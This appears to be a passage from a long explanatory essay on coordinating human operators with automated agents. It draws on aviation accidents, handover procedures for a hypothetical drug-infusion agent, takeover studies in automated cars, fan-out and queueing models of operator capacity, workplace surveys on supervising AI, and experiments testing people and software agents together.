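The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the engine and his failure to monitor the instruments, and that his over-reliance on the autopilot contributed. His training had recommended disconnecting the autopilot when the engine first failed. If he had done so, he would have felt the growing pull in his hands, so taking full manual control early was the better choice here. But the NTSB also found that the autopilot "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, which is a problem for the designer to fix.

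Norman's fuel-leak case, from a 1987 incident report, has the same mechanism but ended much better. Soon after an airliner levelled off at 35,000 feet, the second officer mentioned that the level in tank 3 was dropping, although he was feeding all three engines from tank 2. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window, then noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right and had the first officer disconnect the autopilot to check. The aircraft started to roll. Fuel was pouring from the wing, and the two sides were about 2,000 pounds out of balance.

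This crew took over early and on purpose because someone mentioned a reading he didn't yet understand. The turned wheel had been in front of all three crew members. Norman later took part in an informal re-enactment in a NASA simulator, and the second officer missed the wheel again, even though he had read the incident report.

The remaining case involved no automation. In 1979 a commuter aircraft was approaching an airport on Cape Cod too low. The first officer said so, but the captain didn't answer. He was incapacitated, and may already have died of a heart attack. But he was also the airline's president, he hardly ever answered, and he often flew low, so the first officer could conclude nothing from his silence. The aircraft crashed, the captain died, and the first officer and six passengers were seriously injured. In earlier tests at United Airlines, captains pretended to be incapacitated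 during simulated approaches. A quarter of the simulated aircraft hit the ground, and the other pilot took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

Like Woods and Sarter, Norman thinks a human pilot in the autopilot's place would probably have mentioned the growing correction. But the Cape Cod crash shows that people can also fail to speak up, so it is fairer to compare the autopilot with a crew that talks. Norman chose the three cases to illustrate an argument, so they can't establish how often automation masks faults this way.

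Automatic systems still hide growing problems from pilots by compensating for them. In January 2021 a Sriwijaya Air Boeing 737 crashed into the sea after leaving Jakarta, killing all 62 people on board, the South China Morning Post reported. AeroInside's *Sriwijaya B735 at Jakarta on Jan 9th 2021* reproduces much of the Indonesian investigators' analysis. The right thrust lever stuck during the climb, and the automatic throttle compensated by pulling the left one further and further back. The autopilot was supposed to be turning right, and it held the control wheel to the right against the growing imbalance until it could correct no further. The aircraft levelled and then rolled left.

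The investigators think the pilot may have seen the wheel turned to the right, assumed the aircraft was rolling too far that way, and corrected in the wrong direction. Norman had treated the wheel as a cue that could have warned the other crews, but here it may have misled the pilot. This is because the wheel shows the correction the autopilot is making but not whether it is working, and an operator needs to see both together.

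### Why simple alarms come too early or too late

The Sriwijaya aircraft had a monitor for this fault, designed to disconnect the automatic throttle when the engines' thrust differed too much and certain other readings were past fixed limits. One of these readings was the angle of the spoilers, panels on the wing that help the aircraft roll, which had to be at least 2.5 degrees. The investigators calculated that the true angle was 3.7 degrees at 07:39:40 and that the monitor should have acted then. It acted 30 seconds later, when the aircraft was already rolling the wrong way. Most likely, it acted late because it was receiving too low a value for the angle. The monitor had no way to signal a possible fault before that limit was reached, and its response was to disconnect the automatic throttle.

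The 747 shows why choosing a better limit is not enough. An alarm set at 8 degrees of wheel might have alerted the crew to the failing engine about three minutes before the upset, but it might also have sounded on flights where the autopilot was only correcting for rough air. An alarm set at 20 degrees would have given few false alarms but left the crew very little time. The same angle can be harmless or serious, depending on how long it has lasted, whether it is growing and how much correction is left.

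Woods and Sarter want signals of difficulty to build up in stages, and they would also have the machine signal when two agents are competing for the same control. One way to set the stages is by the time left before the machine reaches its limit:

time left = (limit − current output) ÷ rate of increase

Suppose the infusion agent can deliver at most 20 millilitres an hour. It is now delivering 12, and the flow needed to hold the same pressure is rising by half a millilitre an hour every minute. It has (20 − 12) ÷ 0.5 = 16 minutes left. If the doctor needs about 6 minutes to find the cause and prepare another treatment, the stages might be:

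- **Above 10 minutes:** the screen marks the rising dose, silently.
- **10 minutes:** the agent reports the trend and asks whether there is a known reason, such as bleeding.
- **6 minutes:** a sound, and a request to prepare to take over.
- **At the limit:** an alarm, with the agent still delivering the maximum flow unless the doctor changes it.

A level of 12 means little by itself, but the doctor can compare 16 minutes with the time their tasks will take. If the readings are noisy, the estimate will fluctuate, so the agent has to average the readings, which delays the warning. The estimate is also useless for sudden failures such as a blocked tube, for which the agent has to sound the alarm immediately.

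*Autonomy Degradation Workspace* is a design concept with a similar aim. A machine that is losing its ability to work alone consults the operator as it would a colleague, early enough for the operator to understand the question and answer it.

Norman doubted that designers could do this in general. Any competent programmer could write a monitor for a wheel that keeps turning or a tank that drains too fast, but only after somebody had thought of that fault. To flag tank 3, a machine needs to represent which tank is supposed to be feeding the engines. A language model can now compare the intended tank with the one in use and describe the mismatch in a sentence, which removes part of the difficulty. Norman also worried that a machine that comments on everything becomes a back-seat driver, and better reasoning doesn't settle how often it should comment.

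### A procedure for handing over control

Even a well-timed warning can lead to a bad transfer if the operator doesn't know what they are taking on. For a planned handover from the infusion agent, five items cover the main ways it can go wrong:

| Item | What the agent reports | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Who has control | The doctor now controls the pressure drug, and the agent still controls the sedative | Both adjust the same drug, or neither does |
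| Current state | Pressure is 58 and falling, and the flow is 18 out of a possible 20 | The doctor starts from an old picture, as the 747 captain did with the bank |
| Actions under way | The agent raised the flow 40 seconds ago, and the full effect is due in 20 seconds | The doctor corrects a fall that is already being corrected |
| Pending actions | The agent had planned to cut the flow in three minutes and has cancelled this | A forgotten instruction takes effect later, or a necessary step gets dropped |
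| Acknowledgement | The doctor confirms which drug they have taken | The agent lets go while the doctor believes it is still working |

Acknowledgement is the easiest part to leave out because it seems to add nothing. On the 747, the first officer asked air traffic control for a lower altitude, was told to stand by, and was cleared to descend fifty seconds after his request. He didn't recall hearing the clearance, and nobody on board acknowledged it. Since controllers expect an answer, the silence showed that something was wrong, and the controller called six more times in little over a minute. This couldn't have saved the aircraft, which was already out of control, but it shows that a required reply lets the sender discover that a message has not arrived. *Ten challenges for making automation a team player in joint human-agent activity* makes the same point about expressions like "roger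 that", which people use when noise or confusion makes it hard to know whether others have noticed something.

Pressing an "OK" button is a weak acknowledgement, since people press such buttons to stop the noise. Having the doctor select or name the drug is somewhat better, because a wrong answer reveals a misunderstanding.

The procedure should depend on who starts the handover. When the doctor wants control, they should get it at once, and the agent can report the other items afterwards. When the agent wants to give up control, it should keep doing the safest thing it can until somebody accepts. If nobody does, it needs another person to call. In an emergency there may be time to state only who has control and the most important reading. These rules follow from the accidents and from the conflicts in the infusion example. They haven't been tested together, and a hospital would want a trial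 before relying on them.

### How long drivers take to resume control

The most extensive experiments on taking over come from partly automated cars, which steer and brake by themselves but may signal the driver to take the wheel. In a typical study, people in a driving simulator read or play a game while the car drives, until it signals them to take over. Researchers time their response and record how well they drive afterwards.

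In *"Take over!" How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave 32 people either five or seven seconds' warning to take back control of an automated car. Those with five seconds acted sooner but generally drove worse, so a short takeover time can mean that the driver was rushed rather than that the system is well designed. When there is no emergency, people take much longer and differ widely. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton let 26 drivers resume control at their own pace, which took them from about 2 seconds to almost 26.

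A driver can also have their hands on the wheel without being in control. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found in *Transition to manual* that drivers needed around 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that people took over more slowly when they were holding a device or doing something that took their eyes off the road. They took over faster in urgent situations and when they had already done so in the same experiment. The last result is a reason for caution, since a driver on an ordinary road may not have had a takeover request for months.

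The times themselves don't apply to an operating room, where the doctor is standing, trained and already attending to the patient, but two of the lessons probably do. Designers should allow for slow operators rather than the average one, and should judge a handover by what happens in the minutes after it. For the infusion agent, that means measuring how far the pressure strays once the doctor has taken over, not how fast the doctor reaches for the pump.

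### A model of when to switch

Warnings and procedures do not specify when control should change hands. In *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, Banik and Hovakimyan (2026) model this decision for teams in which only one party has control at a time. At each step, the model compares the expected future cost of machine control with that of human control, and adds the cost of switching.

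Banik and Hovakimyan's model includes an unusual variable, the operator's tendency to override, *p*, which is the probability that the operator will step in when the machine has not asked them to. Let *D* be the benefit of human control and *h* the burden on the operator of switching attention to the task. An override is worth attempting if the average benefit, *p* × *D*, exceeds *h*, which means *D* must exceed *h* ÷ *p*. With *h* set at 0.3, the benefit must be at least 0.43 for an alert operator (*p* = 0.7) and 1.0 for a distracted one (*p* = 0.3). The machine can therefore perform more than twice as badly with the distracted operator before an override is worth attempting.

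If the machine asks to hand over and the operator agrees, the transfer is certain, but the request adds a loss, *a*. Relying on the operator to step in unprompted minimizes loss only if *p* is at least *h* ÷ (*h* + *a*). With *h* at 0.3 and *a* at 0.2, this threshold is 0.6. The value of an override button depends on how likely the operator is to press it, so if *p* is below the threshold, the machine should ask whenever a transfer is worth making.

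Banik and Hovakimyan tried the model on a simulated drone that had to descend to a set height. Lower costs are better:

| Strategy | Total cost | Average number of switches |
|---|---|---|
| Switching by the model | 40.5 | 1.8 |
| Human control throughout | 43.2 | 0 |
| Machine control throughout | 45.6 | 0 |
| Human control whenever the error passes a fixed limit | 55.3 | 0.92 |

The model's cost was 6% lower than that of the human alone and 11% lower than that of the machine alone. The paper's conclusion gives savings of 35% and 47%, which don't match its results table. The fixed limit did worst, which is at least consistent with the trouble that simple thresholds cause in aircraft.

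The "human" in this work was a second control program, set to correct errors more forcefully, and it performed at full strength as soon as it took over. The whole descent lasted three seconds, less time than many of the drivers needed to take the wheel. A model that omits the period of poor control after each transfer will tend to recommend too many transfers and to recommend them too late. Banik and Hovakimyan also chose the values of *p* by hand and left trials with real operators to future work.

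The paper suggests estimating *p* in practice by counting how often an operator has overridden the machine while it was in control and had not asked for help. But if the machine works well, a good operator will rarely override it, and will get the same low score as one who has stopped paying attention. The count would have to include only occasions when an override was needed, and someone would have to identify those occasions independently.

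## Estimating how much of the operator's time coordination will take

Every instruction, correction and handover takes some of the operator's time. A design team can estimate how much before it builds the machine, starting with a single hour of work.

### A time balance for one hour

The basic calculation is a subtraction:

time saved = work removed − (instructing + monitoring + correcting + resynchronising)

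Every term is in minutes of the operator's time. Interpreting what the machine does counts as monitoring here, because an observer timing the operator can rarely tell the two apart. Work removed should include only work the operator stops doing. If the anaesthesiologist would still look at the blood pressure, that time doesn't count as work removed.

The figures below, for the infusion agent, are illustrative. A real team would get them by timing doctors with and without a prototype.

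| Minutes of the doctor's time | Quiet hour | Peak hour |
|---|---|---|
| Work removed (adjusting the drug by hand) | 12 | 20 |
| Instructing | 1 | 6 |
| Monitoring | 3 | 9 |
| Correcting | 0 | 5 |
| Resynchronising | 1 | 6 |
| **Time saved** | **7** | **−6** |

The agent takes over more work in the peak hour, yet coordinating with it takes the doctor more time than the agent saves, as the escalation principle predicts. Over an operation with three quiet hours and one peak hour, the agent still saves the doctor 15 minutes, and a vendor could honestly advertise that figure. But the doctor can't use the minutes saved in quiet hours when the surgeon releases the clamp. If the doctor already had 50 minutes of work in the peak hour, the agent raises that to 56.

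The agent may still be worth using when the balance is negative, because steadier blood pressure may justify six minutes of attention if someone has the time. The table also shows where the team might save time during the peak hour, for example by having the doctor do some of the instructing beforehand.

### How many agents one person can handle

An operator who looks after several agents has to divide their attention, and researchers in robotics have a standard way to estimate how far it will stretch. Neglect time (NT) is how long an agent performs acceptably while the operator ignores it. Interaction time (IT) is how long the operator then needs to bring it back up to standard. Fan-out (FO) is the number of agents one person can handle:

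FO = NT ÷ IT + 1

Suppose an agent runs acceptably for 12 minutes and then needs 3 minutes of attention. During those 12 minutes the operator has time for four other agents, so the fan-out is 12 ÷ 3 + 1 = 5.

One operator could handle at most five such agents, and a sensible staffing level would be lower. Five agents would keep the operator busy for all 60 minutes of every hour, and each would have to need help exactly when the operator finished with the previous one.

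Neglect time is also easy to overestimate, as Olsen and Wood found in *Fan-out* (2004). They first measured it without a user, by putting a simulated robot in a random place, giving it a random goal, and timing how long it ran before it arrived or got stuck. These times were much longer than those in real use. Videotapes showed that users redirected robots early when they saw a dead end, and gave them short, easy goals because they didn't trust them with long ones. Because neglect time depends partly on how far operators trust an agent, it can't be read from a vendor's figure for how long the agent can run by itself.

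Interaction time can be mismeasured in a similar way. Olsen and Wood divide it into choosing which robot needs attention, recalling that robot's situation, solving its problem and entering the command. Choosing and recalling should take longer as the number of robots grows, so a team that measures interaction time with one agent and puts it into the formula will get too high an answer.

Both times also change with the pace of work. If an infusion controller can run unattended for only 4 minutes during the peak hour and then needs 4 minutes of attention, the fan-out is 2, but one patient may have six controllers.

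### When agents have to wait

The formula assumes that help arrives the moment an agent needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, add the time that agents spend waiting (WT) to the denominator:

FO = NT ÷ (IT + WT) + 1

If each agent in the example waits 3 minutes for attention, the fan-out drops from 5 to 12 ÷ (3 + 3) + 1 = 3.

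An agent may wait because the operator is busy with another agent, or because the operator hasn't noticed that it needs help. Cummings and Mitchell measured both in an experiment with 12 people, most of them with military or flying experience. Each supervised four simulated drones on a mission against air defences in two half-hour sessions, one with 7 changes of plan and one with 13. The average wait was 35 seconds when the operator was busy with another drone and 264 seconds when the operator hadn't noticed the problem. Unnoticed problems accounted for 63% of all waiting in the easier session and 72% in the harder one.

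Including these waits cut the predicted capacity by 36% to 67%, depending on how much help the software gave. The smallest cut was for the most automated version, which armed and fired weapons by itself unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. The largest cut was for a version that highlighted future busy periods and recommended schedule changes. Operators became so absorbed in perfecting the schedule that they missed drones that needed their attention.

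Only three people used each version, so the ranking of versions could easily change in a larger experiment. The finding about unnoticed problems is more useful to a designer because it suggests that a display showing which agent needs help could raise capacity without any improvement in the agents. Cummings and Mitchell treat the revised formula as a more cautious upper limit, not a prediction of how many drones a person can control.

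### Why the load rises suddenly

Waiting grows much faster than the number of requests. Imagine an engineer on call who answers requests from a large number of software agents. Each request takes 3 minutes on average, so the engineer can handle at most 20 an hour. In the simplest queueing model:

average wait = average time per request × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

| Requests per hour | Share of the hour the engineer is busy | Average wait before the engineer starts |
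|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 1.3 minutes |
| 12 | 60% | 4.5 minutes |
| 16 | 80% | 12 minutes |
| 18 | 90% | 27 minutes |

Going from 12 requests to 16 adds a third to the work but nearly triples the wait. Requests that arrive at random sometimes bunch together, and the engineer needs idle time to work off the backlog. The extra requests take the engineer from 60% busy to 80%, which cuts idle time from 24 minutes an hour to 12.

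The model assumes that:

- requests arrive at random, independently of each other and at a steady average rate
- most requests are short and a few are long (an exponential distribution)
- one person answers them in order and has no other duties
- no request goes away by itself
- the pace lasts long enough for the queue to settle

The waits would be half as long if every request took exactly 3 minutes, and longer if one fault set off requests from many agents at once, which is likely in an outage. The model also overestimates the wait when there are only a few agents, because an agent that is already waiting doesn't send new requests. If neglect times also vary at random, four agents with an average neglect time of 12 minutes would wait about 2.4 minutes on average, rather than the model's estimate of 12.

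Experiments suggest that operators get into difficulty well before their time is fully occupied. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy for more than 70% of the time. In *Human Supervisory Control Challenges in Network Centric Operations*, Cummings, Mitchell and Sheridan describe a simulation in which operators did significantly worse with 16 missiles than with 8 or 12, at both a slow and a fast pace. Three of the 12-minute agents would keep an operator busy 60% of the time, so a 70% limit would allow three but not four. The doctor with 50 minutes of work in the peak hour was over that limit even before the infusion agent was added.

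### When the agents depend on each other

Fan-out does not account for dependencies between agents, which exist in many real combinations. Sedatives tend to lower blood pressure, for example, so a doctor who changes the dose on a sedation agent may also have to adjust the agent that controls blood pressure.

*Assessing cooperation in human control of heterogeneous robots* (Wang, Wang and Lewis, 2008) extended the neglect-time model to robots that must be kept in step with one another. Its measure, coordination demand, is the share of one robot's neglect time that the operator must spend controlling other robots to keep them in step with it. If a robot can run unattended for 10 minutes and the operator spends 4 of them controlling its partner, the coordination demand is 0.4 and the operator has 6 minutes free. The measure runs from 0, when the robots are independent, to 1, when keeping them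 in step takes all of the neglect time.

In a test of coordination demand, 14 people used two simulated robots to push a box along a corridor, with a simple matching task to do whenever they had time. When they steered both robots by hand, none of them managed any of the matching task, so coordination demand was 1. It was lower when they could give each robot a destination and let it drive there. Pairing a robot with a less capable model, instead of an identical one, raised the coordination demand for that robot. With mismatched robots, the box moved unevenly and people had to correct it more often.

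In a second, more realistic experiment, nineteen people searched a simulated damaged building with six robots. Three robots mapped the building with laser scanners, and three could find victims with cameras. To record a victim, a camera robot had to be in an area that a scanner robot had already mapped. When each scanner robot automatically followed a camera robot, coordination demand for the camera robots fell sharply and people spent less time controlling the team. They also found slightly more victims, though that difference could be due to chance.

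Low coordination demand is not always good. Giving the scanners a range of 20 metres instead of 5 raised coordination demand for the scanner robots, but participants found more victims. Some participants had low coordination demand because they ignored some of their robots for much of the session. Coordination demand didn't predict the number of victims found, so a team should use it to see how the operator spends time and judge performance separately.

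### Coordination costs in a software outage

These formulas all omit some of the coordination work in real incidents. Laura Maguire, writing in ACM Queue about engineers who keep online services running, describes an outage that began at 9:22 one morning, when a user asked whether other people were seeing errors. A minute later, five engineers were checking logs and dashboards. Within seven minutes they had proposed eight explanations and ruled out five. Within ten minutes, ten people were responding, and they had contacted 4,700 users and asked three other support teams for help.

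Much of this activity is coordination rather than diagnosis. To bring in one more engineer, somebody has to notice that the team needs help, work out which skills it lacks, find out who is available, contact them, wait for a reply, prepare a briefing and give them access to the tools. The newcomer then has to ask questions, which interrupts everyone else. Some engineers escape to a private channel to think, and the rest of the team loses track of what they find. Maguire considers this a reasonable response to coordination that has become too demanding, though reviewers after the incident often treat it as a breach of procedure.

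A common remedy is to put one incident commander in charge of coordinating everybody. This works in routine outages, but in a fast-moving outage the commander tends to become a bottleneck, like the single engineer in the queueing table.

Tools also create work, almost all of it for people. With a monitoring tool, the engineers have to choose it, configure it, learn how it behaves, relearn it when new features arrive, and put up with alerts that arrive regardless of what else is happening. Most of this work happens outside incidents, so an hourly balance leaves it out unless the team adds a share of it. If set-up and upkeep take 40 hours a year and the tool is in use for 400, that adds 6 minutes to each hour of use. This would nearly cancel the 7 minutes that the infusion agent saves in a quiet hour.

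Maguire lists these coordination demands but doesn't say how many minutes each takes. A team can time some of them from its own chat logs, which show when somebody asked for help and when the new person first contributed something useful.

### What workers report about supervising AI

Surveys of office workers do put hours on the work of supervising AI. Hinds, Hoffman and colleagues (2026), in *The Work AI Index 2026*, surveyed 6,000 full-time employees in the United States, Britain and Australia who work mainly on computers. On average, users said they spent 6.4 hours a week making AI usable, which the report calls "botsitting". The breakdown resembles the terms of the time balance:

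| Activity | Hours per week | Nearest term in the time balance |
|---|---|---|
| Giving the AI context | 2.3 | Instructing |
| Supervising its output | 2.2 | Monitoring |
| Debugging | 1.7 | Correcting |
| Cleaning up and switching tools | 0.2 | Correcting and resynchronising |

Workers also said that AI saved them about 11 hours a week. Subtracting the supervision time leaves 4.6 hours, but this is right only if they had not already subtracted it in their estimate. Glean, which published the survey, sells AI software to employers. The survey covered AI tools in general, so "supervising" may include rereading a draft email as well as directing an agent.

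Other surveys found very different time savings. In the US Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026), people who had used AI at work in the past week estimated how many more hours they would have needed without it. A quarter said less than one hour, and 31% said one to two. In BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), 42% of office employees without managerial duties who use AI regularly reported saving at least a full workday each week. Some of the gap must come from the different samples, since regular users have more to gain than people who tried a chatbot once in the past week.

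People can be wrong about whether AI saved them time. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) cites a 2025 randomised trial in which 16 experienced programmers completed 246 tasks, some with AI and some without. They were 19% slower with AI but believed they were 20% faster. Coding agents have improved enormously since then, so the slowdown is a poor guide to current tools, but we have less reason to think that people have become better at judging their own speed. A team that wants numbers for its time balance should therefore measure how long the work takes rather than rely on people's estimates.

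It should also be careful about treating supervision as waste. In the survey by Hinds and colleagues, workers who reported gains in both productivity and quality spent 40% of their AI time on botsitting, compared with 33% among those who gained least. 39% of respondents said they sometimes delivered AI-assisted work they hadn't fully checked. Low supervision time can therefore mean either that the machine needs little checking or that people aren't checking its work.

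An estimate in hours also leaves out how tiring the work is. In *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"*, Bedard, Kropp and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,488 US workers at large companies. They asked whether the workers had ever experienced mental fatigue from using, interacting with or overseeing AI tools beyond their cognitive capacity (Axios, *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds*, 2026). Of those who used AI, 14% said yes. The share ranged from 5.6% in legal and compliance jobs to 25.9% in marketing (HCAMag, *Too much AI causing 'brain fry' among employees*). Those who said yes also reported 39% more major errors.

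Oversight appears to be the most tiring part. The Decoder's *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits* reports that people whose work involved a lot of oversight described 14% more mental effort and 19% more information overload. But burnout scores were 15% lower among people who used AI to replace repetitive tasks.

These results fit the idea that coordination burdens people, but they are weak evidence of how large the burden is. Because the question included the word "ever", the results count people who felt the fatigue for only one afternoon. The question also named AI as the cause. People reported their own errors. Those who were already exhausted may have found oversight harder, which would produce the same correlation. The Boston Consulting Group ran the study and sells advice on introducing AI.

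The study has also led to a rule of thumb that three is the limit. According to The Decoder, people's ratings of their own productivity peaked when they used three AI tools at once and fell when they used more than four. HCAMag quotes the researchers as warning about more than three agents. The difference between tools and agents matters because an agent that changes a live system can't be left unattended all day, as a tool that waits for a question can. An engineer's limit could be higher or lower than three, depending on the agents' neglect and interaction times.

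### Do more capable agents need less coordination?

One might expect this whole problem to shrink as agents improve. Two theoretical papers from 2026 look at how far that can go.

Liang treats a task as a series of decisions, some of which are novel, meaning that the agent can't reliably predict what the person wants. The person has to specify the novel ones, check the output, correct errors and divide the task into pieces. In the model, each of these takes effort proportional to the length of the task. A better agent lowers the effort per decision, but a task twice as long still takes twice the effort. This held in a pair of simulations where 30% of the decisions were novel and a better agent cut human effort from 0.84 units per decision to 0.36.

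The simulation can't confirm the theory because, as Liang acknowledges, the proportionality is built into the simulation. Liang also writes that human effort would grow more slowly than the task, rather than in proportion to it, if the agent learned enough along the way to need fewer and fewer instructions. Effort would stop growing altogether if nothing in the task were novel and the agent could do all the checking and correcting itself.

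For most operators, the effort per decision matters more than how effort grows with task length, because a better agent does not make their tasks much longer. A heart operation, for example, does not become ten times longer when the infusion agent improves. The effort per decision, however, can fall a long way as the agent improves. Suppose an operator wants at least an 80% chance that the agent has made no mistake since the last check. If the agent gets 95% of its steps right, the operator must check every 4 steps. At 99% the operator must check every 22 steps, and at 99.9% every 223. Checking still grows with the length of the task, but an agent that is 99.9% accurate needs about one fiftieth as much of it as one that is 95% accurate.

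Loosmore (2026), in *Leverage Laws*, is more optimistic. He divides the time people would need to do the agent's work themselves by the time they spend planning the task, answering the agent's questions and reviewing the result. If an agent does a job that would take a person 4 hours, and the person spends 10 minutes on planning, 10 minutes on questions and 20 minutes on review, the ratio is 240 ÷ 40 = 6. A ratio below 1 means that people spend more time on the agent than it saves them.

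On this account, the agent needs a certain amount of information to do the job, and the operator has to supply whatever is left out during planning later, by answering questions or making corrections. The agent asks fewer questions as it builds up a memory of earlier work, and automatic checks and other agents can take over the review. In the limit, only planning remains, because somebody still has to supply whatever is new about the task. If the task recurs, the time spent planning can be spread over many runs.

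Loosmore proposes this as a framework for measurement but has no measurements yet. It differs from Liang's model mainly on checking, which Loosmore expects to disappear and Liang expects to remain in most work that calls for human judgement. Whether checking disappears probably depends on the task. A programmer can often write a test that shows whether code works, but a test that shows whether a bleeding patient is getting the right treatment is much harder to write.

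The optimistic limit also fits poorly with work that unfolds in real time, because Loosmore assumes that the agent's questions concern things the person could have explained at the start. In an operating room, some information doesn't exist at the start. Nobody can tell the infusion agent before the operation that the surgeon will release the clamp ten minutes late, so the agent will need that update when it happens, however good its memory is.

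The experiments had mixed results. In the drone simulation, the two most automated versions shortened the time people took to solve a problem once they turned to it. But automation had no clear overall effect on how long problems went unnoticed, and unnoticed problems caused most of the waiting. In Johnson and colleagues' block-carrying game, greater autonomy made the agent less demanding to manage but led to more wasted trips and blocked doorways. Coordination fell most clearly in the search experiment, when the scanner robots gained the ability to follow the camera robots, which people had been coordinating by hand.

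Under the law of stretched systems, employers may also use up whatever time a better agent saves. If the agent needs 60% less attention per task but the employer assigns three times as many tasks, the total attention needed rises by 20%. In the survey by Hinds and colleagues, 74% of heavy AI users reported frequent botsitting, compared with 35% of light users. This is consistent with the law, but the survey compared levels of AI use, not better and worse agents.

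Faster agents may also affect the operator's colleagues, who have more output to fit together. In Liang's model, the coordination burden of adding a person to a team triples when agents make everyone ten times as productive, though Liang chose the numbers as an illustration.

The claim that more capable agents need less coordination is plausible for a single task of a familiar kind, but much less certain for an operator's whole shift. A buyer can test it by giving the old and new versions of an agent the same work at the same pace and timing each part of the balance separately. Suppose a new infusion agent halves the time the doctor spends instructing and correcting it in the peak hour. The doctor then spends 3 + 9 + 2.5 + 6 = 20.5 minutes on coordination to save 20 minutes of work, and still loses half a minute. If a better display also halved the monitoring time, the doctor would gain 4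 minutes.

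## Testing the operator and the machine together

Timing an operator's work shows how much time coordination takes but not whether it succeeds. To test that for the infusion agent, a team has to put trained doctors and the agent through difficult cases together and see what happens to the patient.

### What a test of the machine alone leaves out

Singh and Szajnfarber (2025), in *A New Test & Evaluation Regime for Human-AI Systems*, observe that testers have concentrated on how well the equipment performs rather than on how it works with its operators. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, similarly complain that most evaluations in AI research measure what a system can do by itself.

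Tests without a real user can favour the wrong agent. Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, gave ten research tasks to an agent built on GPT-5-mini, a small language model. With no way to consult a user, the agent scored 0.39. When they added a tool for asking questions and encouraged the agent to use it, it asked one question across all ten tasks and scored 0.36. When they told it to ask before every action, it asked 92 questions and scored 0.24. But no user was there to answer, and each question got the same automatic message to carry on. The scores could reflect the drawbacks of asking but none of the benefits, so a developer who went by them would choose the agent that never asks.

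### A software pilot in a drone crew

In *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players*, Cooke, Demir and McNeese (2016) tested the same software agent both alone and with people. The agent pilots a simulated reconnaissance drone as one of a crew of three, who communicate by typed messages. For each target, the navigator sends the pilot the details, the pilot agrees on a height and speed with the photographer, and the photographer tells the others when the picture is good enough. A mission lasts up to 40 minutes.

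The US Air Force Research Laboratory built the agent. In 120 trial runs with simple programs in the other two roles, the agent scored 889 for its flying. Human novices later averaged about 765, which suggests that the agent flew better than they did.

The main experiment had 30 crews and 70 human participants. The navigator and photographer were always newcomers. The pilot was the software agent in ten crews, another newcomer in ten, and in the other ten an experienced member of the research team who followed a script for requesting and passing on information at the right time. Each crew flew five missions. *Teaming With a Synthetic Teammate* (McNeese, Demir and colleagues, 2018) also compares these three kinds of crew.

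| Measure (average) | Software pilot | Novice pilot | Expert pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crew's mission score | 293 | 249 | 398 |
| Pilot's own score | 608 | 765 | 854 |
| Efficiency at each target | 820 | 866 | 939 |
| Status updates within the crew | 14.9 | 19.3 | 25.5 |

When people filled the other roles, the agent's own score fell from 889 to 608. It had trouble interpreting the variety of messages people typed, so the researchers gave its crewmates a message template. In four missions it stopped responding even to well-formed messages, and the researchers estimated the missing scores statistically.

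The crews with the agent had about the same mission scores as all-novice crews, and the difference could be chance. But they were less efficient at each target, and their mission scores fell over the five missions, while only the expert's crews improved.

The crews' messages suggest why. Crews with the agent sent the fewest status updates and repeated their requests most often. Lyons, Sycara and colleagues note in *Human–Autonomy Teaming* (2021) that teams generally perform better when members volunteer information. A photographer who already knows the drone's height and speed can set the camera before the drone reaches the target. If the pilot hasn't sent them, the photographer has to ask and wait while the drone is over the target. Questions about what others were doing fell by about half between the first mission and the last in all-novice crews, as they would if people were learning what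 their crewmates needed, but didn't fall in crews with the agent.

Cooke and colleagues describe the agent's crews as "pulling" information more than "pushing" it. Their counts are better evidence that these crews pushed little than that they pulled a lot, because they asked fewer questions than the novice crews throughout. The missing updates may have led people to ask more, or people may have given up asking and worked with the information they had.

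The expert's crews scored 60% more than the novice crews, though only one of the three members was different. Their odds of overcoming a "roadblock", such as a new target that appeared during the mission, were about four times those of the novice crews and seven times those of the agent's crews. Better communication can't explain all of this, since the expert also flew better, but the results still show how much a crew can gain from one member who shares information at the right moment.

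Current language models would understand the crew's messages far better than this agent did. They still might not volunteer the drone's height at the right time, and the record of the agent that asked one question in ten tasks is not encouraging.

### Why users' opinions are a poor substitute

In an earlier experiment by Cooke and colleagues, all the pilots were people, but half of the 20 crews were told that theirs was a computer program. The two groups performed almost identically, scoring 256 and 259. Yet crewmates who were told that the pilot was a program rated it more highly, were keener to work with it again, and reported a lower workload by the last mission. The label changed their opinions even though 90% of them, when asked a leading question afterwards, said they had at some point suspected that the pilot was human.

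Team members can also judge their team too harshly. In *Who/What Is My Teammate?*, McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021) compared teams on a simulated emergency-response task. Teams that mixed people and AI agents scored higher than all-human teams, but their members rated the team's shared understanding 58% lower. These ratings did not predict performance.

Operators' opinions are still worth collecting, because operators can point out an irritating alarm or a confusing screen, and they may switch off an agent they dislike. But a satisfaction survey would have favoured the supposed software pilot over a human one, even though the crews' performance did not differ.

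### When the AI is right and when it misleads

Testing people and machine together will still miss the danger if the cases are ones the machine handles well. Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods ran an experiment on this with 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, described in AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (2025). Each participant reviewed ten past intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient. The screen always showed vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the condition, it also showed:

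- nothing more
- an AI prediction, as a percentage, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care
- AI notes marking the data relevant to the patient's condition
- both the prediction and the notes

The study measured how well participants distinguished emergencies from other cases with and without AI. With AI, they did 53% to 67% better when its predictions were most accurate and 96% to 120% worse when its predictions were most misleading. A 100% loss means they could not distinguish the two kinds of patient at all, and a larger loss means they were more worried about patients who were not emergencies than about those who were.

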